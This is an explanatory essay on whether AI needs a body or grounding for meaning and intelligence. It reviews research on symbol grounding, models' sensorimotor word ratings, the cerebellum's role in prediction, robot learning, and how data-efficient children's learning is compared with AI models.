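In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tried to show that this lack of meaning would have practical consequences. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages, but it has never seen anything on land. When the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

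Current language models give sensible advice about bears because their training text includes far more than two people's messages. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim that meaning can't be learned from text alone. But if a model that hasn't learned meaning can still give this advice, the quality of a model's answers doesn't show whether it has learned meaning.

### Whether a network's numbers can refer to things

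A transformer works with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of arbitrary symbols, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. This might seem to get around Harnad's second premise. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that a vector connected only to other vectors is in the same position as a symbol connected only to other symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by grounding:

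- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "Paris" to the city.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- *Relational* grounding connects it to other representations, such as "cat" to "animal".
- *Communicative* grounding is the shared understanding that people build up in a conversation.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects what a system says to a store of facts.

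Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's symbol grounding problem is about reference. This matters for the debate about bodies because reference doesn't always need perception. People refer to Julius Caesar and to electrons without having seen either.

Some philosophical theories explain reference by causal history. Roughly, an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing, and if the system has the state because the information was useful. Pretraining meets the first condition, since the world affected the writers and the writers produced the text. It is less clear that it meets the second, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the text is true.

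Mollo and Millière think that training on human preferences can fill this gap. Suppose raters are asked for Australia's capital and prefer the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true. Training then strengthens whatever internal states led to that answer, because they were right about Canberra. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière also accept that some models can refer to things in limited domains without this training. They take no position on whether any model *understands* language.

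Raters may reward false claims that they believe, but the model is still learning about Canberra, as a child is when a teacher gets a fact about the city wrong. A better objection is that the model's connection to the city depends entirely on other people's senses, so it can't check anything for itself.

Tools partly answer this objection. If an agent deletes a file and then gets an error when it tries to open it, the agent has its own causal connection to the file. Much of what office workers write about is also digital, such as an invoice, a spreadsheet cell or a function in a program, and an agent with the right permissions can inspect and change it directly. But the agent needs a camera or a person in the warehouse to find out whether the goods on the invoice arrived damaged.

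### Two views on whether intelligence needs a body

Harnad's argument is about meaning, but the dispute between *NeuroAI and Beyond* and Ma and Narayanan is about intelligence as a whole. *NeuroAI and Beyond* argues from known examples that a body is necessary, whereas Ma and Narayanan require only grounding. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and argue that software could have each of them:

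| Property | What Ma and Narayanan think it takes | Needs grounding? | Needs a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Ranking some states of the world above others | Yes | No |
| Predictive ability | Finding patterns in a signal | No | No |
| Understanding of causes | Acting and observing what changes | Yes | No |
| Learning from experience | Judging results and using them to do better | Yes | No |

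Ma and Narayanan's argument depends largely on how they define intelligence. They chose the four properties in their definition so that any agent with all of them would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, none of which mentions a body. They classify emotion, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals as human properties that intelligence doesn't require. They also leave out physical intuition, such as a sense of when a full cup will spill. They argue that a system could in theory learn this from images and sound, but concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it. So someone who counts physical intuition as part of intelligence could accept the rest of their argument and still conclude that AI developers need to build robots. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

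*NeuroAI and Beyond* also chooses definitions that favour its conclusion. It defines intelligence broadly as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, which makes it hard for any office software to qualify. But its definition of an embodied system is loose enough to include simulated systems that sense their surroundings, act on them and keep the same identity over time, although it adds that such systems generally have a body with physical constraints. Ma and Narayanan count only presence in physical space as embodiment. Their imagined agent, which earns money online and keeps its memories in files, is not embodied by their definition but comes close by the one in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. The two papers therefore disagree less about what to build than their conclusions suggest.

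"Grounding" is also a flexible word. Ma and Narayanan define it as tying symbols to a reality outside them, but some of their examples of learning from experience are programs that play chess and Go. A chess program's symbols stand for pieces that need not exist outside the game. If this counts as grounding, almost any program that gets feedback from an environment with consistent rules is grounded, and requiring grounding rules out little.

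In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue, without relying on a particular definition of intelligence, that language only describes the world and leaves out most of what a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that someone has cleaned and cooked it, and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill.

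This shows that somebody had to eat the bananas, but not that everyone who gives advice about bananas must have done so. A lifelong vegetarian, for example, can know how long to cook pork. Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, without an agreed test for general intelligence, most researchers would be convinced only by a robot that coped with the real world for a long time. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't establish what intelligence requires.

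Another objection is that some knowledge is never put into words. Ma and Narayanan reply that computers aren't limited to words. Digital samples can capture a continuous signal completely if they are taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples of sound per second, which is enough to capture the highest pitches people hear, at about 20,000 cycles per second. This is a good answer for systems that learn from recordings, but not for a system that learns only from text, because text can describe a sound but doesn't sample it.

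### How models rate words

Psychologists have collected word ratings that can help show what text leaves out. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two sets of these ratings, in which thousands of people had rated English words on 18 dimensions. Seven were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience what the word names by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the leg or torso. The researchers had four models rate the same words, with about 4,442 words in the sensory and movement comparisons. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

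They then compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. This table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well:

| Model | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

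The models clearly did worse on the senses and worst on movement. But GPT-4's ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions agreed with individual people's ratings slightly better than those people's ratings agreed with each other. This can happen because individual ratings vary, so a model that gives roughly average ratings can be closer to each person than two people are to each other. The test is therefore fairly lenient, which makes the other models' failures more striking.

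OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Google trained Gemini on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. To find out whether images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each dimension was related to vision in the human ratings. How easily people can picture a thing was strongly related to vision (a correlation of 0.69), while taste was unrelated (0.01). GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in the dimensions closest to vision. This closeness accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and 26 per cent between Google's.

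GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained without images, did about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same gain.

These models are also old. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023 and used the first version of Gemini. They suggest that the results on movement were weak either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. More text about movement would help in the first case but not in the second.

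In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on people's sensorimotor ratings of English words. The correlation between the pattern of word similarities in the model's ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58. The model has never touched or smelled anything, so it doesn't need a body to give humanlike ratings.

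The model may have learned less about the senses than these figures suggest. When Wu and colleagues presented the training material as questions and answers instead of ratings, the model's ratings improved much less. For touch, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings. A person who had learned what velvet feels like could use that knowledge in either format. The model seems to have learned something about the senses, but also how to fill in a rating scale.

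### What comes to mind for abstract words

Rating questions specify which aspect of a word to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models say without that cue. They asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations with other words. The researchers checked whether the models and people used each category for the same nouns.

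No model's answers had an average correlation above about 0.37 with people's, but the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more associations with other words than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Their answers were also more similar to each other's than to people's. A second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave similar results, with a best score of 0.36.

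When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best correlation with people's ratings rose to 0.76. The paper gives two estimates of how well groups of people would agree with each other, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. If the second is right, the best model agreed with people almost as well as groups of people would agree with each other. Some of the newest models still did poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 on the sensory dimensions but only 0.12 on movement.

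The figure of 0.97 makes the gap in the listing task look larger than it would for any one person, because averaging over a group removes individual quirks. The standard formula for this effect is

*R* = *Nr* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between two individuals and *R* is the correlation between the averages of two groups of *N* people. The second experiment had about 30 people per word and an *R* of 0.91, which makes *r* about 0.25. One person's answers would then have a correlation of about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48, with the group average. The best model's 0.36 is lower than that, but not by nearly as much as the comparison with 0.91 suggests.

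### Whether unusual associations mean less understanding

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models don't ground abstract words as people do, and that more text and larger models probably won't change this. But their scores for how humanlike a model's associations are don't reliably show how well it understands. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, and Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored highest in the first experiment. Both scored higher than GPT-5.4 (0.30) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.26), which are far better at difficult work. If unusual associations came from poor understanding, the more capable models should have had more humanlike associations.

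People with different backgrounds also associate different things with the same concept. A judge asked about justice may think of precedent and procedure, while other people think of anger at being cheated, but we wouldn't conclude that the judge understands justice less.

Models may also represent information that doesn't appear in their writing. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, compared short stories by people and by 19 models. Every model used a different amount of sensory language than people did. Gemini models mostly used more, and most models from other companies used less. In five older or smaller models, the researchers could partly predict from a model's internal numbers how much sensory language a human-written story contained. So at least some models represent this information, whether or not they use it when they write.

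Hicke and colleagues suspect that preference training discourages sensory language. In a well-known set of training examples, the answers raters rejected had more language about sight, touch and hand movements than the answers they preferred. But the preferred answers had slightly more language about internal sensations, so preference training can't easily explain why Chlapanis and colleagues found so few internal states in the models' lists.

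None of these studies tested whether a model with unusual associations does a job worse. Bakshi argues that an agent whose symbols are cut off from the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract. A witness must have perceived the events, but the lawyer who questions the witness and the accountant who audits a factory's books need not have.

The effects are more likely to show up in work that depends on readers' unprompted reactions, such as advertising, fiction or a letter to a bereaved customer. A model that links a word first to other words may miss what the reader will feel. Models do much better when someone names the dimension to consider, so telling them to consider the reader's feelings might be enough to fix this. Poor knowledge of movement could be more serious in a manual for lifting hospital patients, where a plausible but wrong sentence about where to put one's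 weight could injure somebody.

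## Movement: the cerebellum, physical skill and robots

Lifting a patient, unlike writing the manual, means controlling the body with information that is always slightly out of date, because signals from the eyes and muscles take time to reach the brain. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, put the delay in correcting a movement by sight at 100 to 300 milliseconds. The leading theory of the cerebellum is that it makes up for such delays by predicting the signals the senses are about to send.

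### Reaching for a cup

Suppose a hand is moving towards a cup at 50 centimetres per second and visual feedback takes 200 milliseconds. The brain then sees the hand 10 centimetres behind its true position. If it waited to see the hand arrive before braking, the hand would knock the cup over. According to the theory, the brain avoids this in four steps:

- The motor cortex sends a command to the arm and a copy of the command to the cerebellum.
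- The cerebellum combines the copy with the latest information about the arm and predicts where the hand is now. Researchers call this a forward model.
- The brain uses the prediction to adjust the command, so the arm starts to slow down in time.
- When the real signals arrive, the brain compares them with the prediction. Any difference, perhaps because of a heavy sleeve, leads to a correction and also trains the forward model.

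The senses are noisy as well as slow, so the brain does better to combine them with the prediction than to rely on either alone. A simple way to do this is

estimate = prediction + *k* × (measurement − prediction)

where *k* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the senses are more reliable. If the forward model puts the hand 12 centimetres from the cup, the senses suggest 10 and *k* is 0.25, the estimate is 11.5. In dim light, *k* should be smaller.

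Miall and colleagues tested the theory by briefly disturbing the cerebellum in 32 healthy people. Each person moved a hand slowly to the right without seeing it. When they heard a sound, they had to point quickly at a target up and to the left. On half of the trials, a magnetic coil sent three pulses into the cerebellum just after the sound. The hand then started about 5 degrees off course, as if the person had planned the movement from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. In another 13 people, who were moving to the left when they heard the sound, the error was in the opposite direction. When the hand was still, so that old information about its position remained accurate, the pulses had no more effect than pulses to the neck or to other parts of the brain.

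*Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* reports that people with cerebellar disorders have trouble adapting when something pushes their arm off course as they reach, or when a display rotates what they see. Their movements are clumsy and badly timed, but they aren't paralysed.

### The cerebellum's disputed part in thought

Experiments that traced connections in monkeys have found that the cerebellum sends output to the motor cortex and to cortical areas involved in planning and attention. Some of these areas send signals back to the same parts of the cerebellum, forming closed loops. Neuroscientists used to think that the cerebellum collected information from many cortical areas but sent its output only to the motor cortex. In Caligiore, Pezzulo and colleagues' *Consensus Paper* (2016), Miall suggests that the cerebellum may do a single job, short-term prediction, for all the areas it serves.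 If so, it might help people predict the end of a sentence in much the same way as it helps them reach for a cup.

Schmahmann and Sherman (1998), in *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, examined 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum, mostly strokes. Eighteen had problems with executive functions such as planning and switching between tasks, 19 had trouble drawing or copying diagrams, and 14 were poor at mental arithmetic. Fifteen had difficulty regulating their behaviour, and some made flippant or inappropriate remarks. Damage to the front of the cerebellum caused only minor problems with thinking. The researchers hadn't chosen patients for their cognitive problems, but they saw most of the patients within weeks of the illness, when deficits tend to be at their worst.

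Larger samples confirm the average effect. *Cognition in cerebellar disorders* (Reumers, Bongaerts and colleagues, 2025) combined 129 studies of 3,140 patients, who did worse than healthy people in all nine areas of thinking. The average patient processed information more slowly than about 80 per cent of healthy people (a gap of 0.83 standard deviations) and had a worse working memory than about 68 per cent (0.48 standard deviations). Most of these patients had degenerative diseases, which can also damage other parts of the brain, and people whose damage was confined to the cerebellum generally did better. Studies that found problems with language or executive function also seemed more likely to be published.

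Diagnosing the syndrome in a particular patient is harder. Thieme, Rubarth and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing selectivity of the Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome Scale*, gave the standard screening test to 209 patients and 232 healthy people. The original scoring method flagged 87 per cent of the patients but also 67 per cent of the healthy people. After the researchers corrected total scores for age, education and sex, the test flagged only 13 per cent of the healthy people but missed about half of the patients.

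People born without a cerebellum are a stronger test of whether thought requires one. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old woman who went to doctors with back pain and whose scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She had developed slowly as a child, her speech was slurred and she had broken bones in many falls, but she was an accountant. The other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, had even more trouble with speech and coordination and had left school after fifth grade.

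Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, say that every well-studied case shows some impairment of both movement and thought, contrary to the popular story that people born without a cerebellum live normal lives. The published cases vary greatly. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a woman with mild cognitive impairment and a man with severe impairment, both of whom had a small remnant of the cerebellum. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, cite a 22-year-old man with movement problems but typical cognitive development. They also followed a girl whose thinking and behaviour got worse in adolescence, but she also had a malformed cortex and rare gene variants.

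A missing cerebellum can also limit what a child gets to learn. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* describes a 24-year-old Chinese woman born without one. She couldn't speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven, and she never went to school. Low test scores in someone like her might partly reflect the lack of schooling.

Leck and Pickett give no intelligence scores for the accountant, so she may have had subtle difficulties. But unless the scans were wrong, a person can do professional cognitive work with only a fifth of the usual number of brain neurons. This is compatible with Fiez and Stoodley's view that the cerebellum makes thinking faster and more accurate, and helps people learn, but doesn't store the knowledge they think with. An AI system without a cerebellum might therefore need more training or computing power, but we have no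 good grounds for thinking it couldn't reason.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined sensing and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

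The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox depends on which tasks people compare. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. The evolutionary explanation is also a poor guide to which abilities machines will acquire first. Vision is ancient, but computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled images and fast enough processors.

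Another explanation is that robots lack data. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning, but not the forces their fingers apply to a shirt button. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets that much experience in a little over two years.

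However, more data may not be enough. Another company, Generalist AI, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data, equal to about 62 years of a person's waking life, but its robots were still not more dexterous than adults.

### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

One way to connect a language model to a robot is to have the model write a plan and leave the movements to separate programs. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field, say that robots often depend on rigid programs made for particular tasks. A vision-language-action model instead produces the motor commands itself. It typically works like this:

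1. The robot's cameras take pictures, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. An image network divides each picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with words.
3. A transformer that developers have already trained on images and text from the web processes the patches and the instruction together.
4. The model outputs commands for the arm and gripper.
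5. The robot carries out some of the commands, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

Models differ mostly in the fourth step. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) generates commands the same way it generates words. The range of each movement is divided into 256 intervals, each with its own token, so a command is a short string of tokens for position, rotation and grip. The largest version produces only one to three commands per second. π0 adds a smaller network that starts with random numbers and refines them over ten rounds into 50 commands, enough for one second of smooth movement.

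These robots also have to cope with delays. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model took about 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to new commands, which is within the human range for visual feedback. The robot can keep moving in the meantime by following earlier commands, but its arm may jerk if the new ones don't fit them. Researchers at Physical Intelligence reduced this problem by having the model plan each new set of commands while treating the next few old ones as fixed. A robot using this method could strike a match. The method deals with the same problem as the cerebellum, but it doesn't require the model to predict what the robot will sense.

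### Results in unfamiliar places

Many robot demonstrations take place in rooms where the robot has practised. To make a model that worked in new homes, Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 (2025) on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they sometimes failed. When the researchers varied the number of training homes, they found that with about 100, the model did about as well in new homes as one that had trained in the test homes.

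Independent tests have produced weaker results. In 2025, a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in its own rooms, with objects and instructions it chose itself. On average, the robot got 42 per cent of the way through a task. It sometimes froze halfway, and it had no memory of what it had just done. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winner scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

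Long jobs are hard for robots because errors add up. If a robot completes each step 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a job of 20 steps only 36 per cent of the time. If it can notice and fix half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 60 per cent. But a robot that learns only from skilled demonstrations seldom sees a mistake, so it doesn't learn what to do after dropping something.

For π*0.6 (2025), Physical Intelligence also trained its model on the robot's own attempts and on corrections by people who took control when it made mistakes. A value function estimated how close the robot was to finishing, which helped the model learn which actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in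 a new home for more than two hours. The results are impressive, but the company chose the tasks and trained the model for them.

In December 2025 the company also tested its robots on chores that a roboticist had proposed as a challenge, such as turning a sock right side out and using a key. After further training on each chore, the robots succeeded about half the time. Most adults would find these chores trivial, so a weaker version of Moravec's paradox still held in 2025. Robots could do many things that Moravec had thought very difficult, but much less reliably than people.

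### What robots learn without moving

A robot needs a body to wash a cup, but it may be able to learn some of what it knows about cups without using that body. Several experiments have measured how much robots can learn in other ways.

The RT-2 researchers compared models that started from random parameters with models that had already learned from web images and text. All of them then trained on the same robot data. The table shows how often they succeeded with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms:

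| Parameters | Training before and alongside the robot data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | None | 9% |
| 5 billion | Web data before | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web data before and alongside | 44% |
| 55 billion | Web data before | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web data before and alongside | 63% |

Pictures and text unrelated to robots therefore made a large difference. A 12-billion-parameter version trained to write a short plan before acting could also use knowledge missing from the robot data, for example to pick an object that would work as a hammer. But the researchers found that the web data only taught the robot when to use movements it already knew. Physical Intelligence got a similar result with its household chores. A model that had learned from web data but not from a broad range of robot data couldn't complete any of them, even after training on each chore.

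Video of people seems to teach robots somewhat more. In another 2025 experiment, Physical Intelligence had people wear head-mounted cameras to record themselves doing tasks. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed someone sorting them by colour. Adding the video nearly doubled the robot's performance on four tests of this kind. The video helped only if the model had already trained on data from many different robots and places, perhaps because that experience let it match a human hand to a gripper.

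V-JEPA 2, which learned mostly from internet video with very little robot data, moved a cup to a new place in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. These were short tabletop tasks, so they don't show that video could replace robot data for folding laundry.

Robots can learn new movements in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The hand's training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The training program kept changing the cube's size, the friction and other conditions, so the hand's movements couldn't depend on any one version of the physics. The real hand solved the cube 60 per cent of the time after an average scramble, but only 20 per cent after the hardest scrambles. Walking transfers better to real robots. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported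 that a four-legged robot trained in simulation had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. Cloth, liquids and soft food are harder to simulate than rocks, which is one reason walking robots improved sooner than robots that cook.

A robot can get much of its knowledge of objects from human-made pictures and text, and some of its skill from training in a simulated body. Handling objects precisely still seems to require data from real robots, though not necessarily from the robot doing the task.

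### Physical reasoning without physical experience

A system that never touches anything might also be worse at *thinking* about physical things, which would matter even for an engineer or an insurance assessor who works entirely at a desk. This handicap is hard to find in written tests. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3 Deep Think model had reached the gold-medal standard on the written part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The human contestants also had to do experiments, which the model did not do. Someone looking at a cracked beam has to work out which forces matter, while a written problem usually includes that information.

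Models have done much worse at judging what they see. IntPhys 2, a test Meta published in June 2025, uses pairs of videos in which one shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were nearly perfect at telling which was which, but most models did little better than chance. The models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

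An earlier experiment suggests that the failures have a cause other than the lack of a body. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which had learned only by predicting missing parts of videos. They measured its prediction error, assuming that an impossible event should be harder to predict than a possible one. Psychologists use the same logic with babies, who look longer at events that surprise them. On an older and easier version of the test, the network picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time, while models that answered questions in words were close to chance. None of these systems had a body, so the difference must have come from how they were built and trained.

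The video network's success didn't carry over to the harder scenes in IntPhys 2, so watching may not be enough. At three or four months, before they can crawl, babies seem to expect hidden objects to keep existing, which suggests people don't need much movement to learn this either. But a baby of that age has already felt weight and pressure. Video doesn't record either directly, and an assessor may need to judge both to tell whether a loaded shelf will hold.

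## Learning from little data and learning throughout life

Children learn from very little data by the standards of AI. By the age of five they handle grammar much as adults do, after hearing roughly 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion words, which is more than 10,000 for every one a 13-year-old has heard, according to the organisers of BabyLM (2026), a yearly competition to train models on small amounts of text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour, while leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

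These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability, because a leading model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child does. Developers can also copy a trained model, so they pay for its slow training only once. Low sample efficiency is a bigger problem when there is little data, as when a model has to learn one client's habits. It also makes new skills expensive to teach. According to the Dwarkesh essay, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

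Researchers have offered three main explanations for how children learn so much from little data: their bodies give them richer data, inborn signals train their brains better, and evolution has already built in much of what they would otherwise have to learn.

### LeCun's estimate of what a child sees

LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of a child's data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of his calculation. It assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that each eye has a million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second each:

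16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun compared this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. He concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data as the model.

The result depends heavily on the rate for each fibre, and 10 bytes (80 bits) per second is high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, or 10 per fibre. Other estimates go as low as 1 million. With everything else unchanged, the totals are:

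| Bits per second per fibre | Visual data by age four | Compared with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 7 times as much |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.7 times as much |

Under either of the lower estimates, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have received more data than the child. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun has also given a more modest version of his comparison, in which the child's visual data is about equal to all the text on the internet, at 10¹⁴ bytes.

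Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun replies that a network which learns by prediction needs this redundancy. But he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that learning this way from video has proved much harder than from text. A model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

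Children born blind are a bigger problem for the argument, because they learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data. Human learning therefore can't require a huge amount of visual data, though a defender of LeCun could count data from touch and hearing instead.

### Training networks on a child's share of data

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. A boy called Sam wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained the network on 61 hours of his footage, about 1 per cent of his waking life over that period. As Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* explains, one part of the network processed single frames and another processed transcripts of what people said to Sam. Each part produced a list of numbers, and training made the two lists more similar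 when a frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If people tended to say "ball" when a ball was in view, the network gradually linked the word to pictures of balls.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four of Sam's frames and had it choose the matching frame. Across 22 words, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67 per cent. Vong's network scored only about 35 per cent on unfamiliar pictures of objects on a plain background. For comparison, most two-year-olds understand about 300 words, according to Scientific American.

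The network had no body, drives or inborn knowledge of language. An outside researcher told Science News, in *How do babies learn words?*, that infants may not need many specialised mechanisms to *begin* learning words. Limiting the claim to the beginning seems fair, since the test covered only names for visible things. The network also had help that babies don't get, because someone had already divided the speech into words. It benefited from Sam's body too, since he turned towards things that interested him and picked them up, and his parents often named whatever he was looking at.

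DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, describes EgoBabyVLM, a test that researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions built from about 1,000 hours of head-camera video. Models that handle images and text did worse than expected on this untidy footage. The researchers think babies' brains have other ways of learning quickly. If so, giving today's networks a child's sensory data won't be enough to make them learn like a child.

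The BabyLM competition addresses a similar question about text by limiting training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the shed are lost" and "The keys to the shed is lost". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed passed 81 per cent of pairs after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent. A network can therefore come close to human performance on common grammar without training on trillions of words.

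Rarer constructions are harder for language models to learn. A small model of an older type barely beat chance on a test of how English forms questions, and training it on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. The BabyLM Challenge lets competitors train their models on the same text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

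Making training data more like a child's has had mixed results. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children. Small models of the same design got the same grammar score whether they were trained on it or on Wikipedia. In the 2025 competition, the only entry trained on both images and text scored 19.9 overall, against 31.1 for the better of the organisers' own image-and-text models and 43.5 for their best text-only model. This is weak evidence against richer data, because the images were captioned pictures that another network had already processed, and the organisers suspect that this held the models back. A separate paper at the same workshop reported a way of combining images and text that beat the organisers' image-and-text models.

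### Marblestone's argument about training signals

Adam Marblestone thinks the brain learns efficiently mainly because of what evolution trains it to do. He argued this in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers usually train a network with one simple rule, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many rules, for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood, that together form a curriculum. For example, a baby might first get a signal for looking at faces and later one for following another person's gaze.

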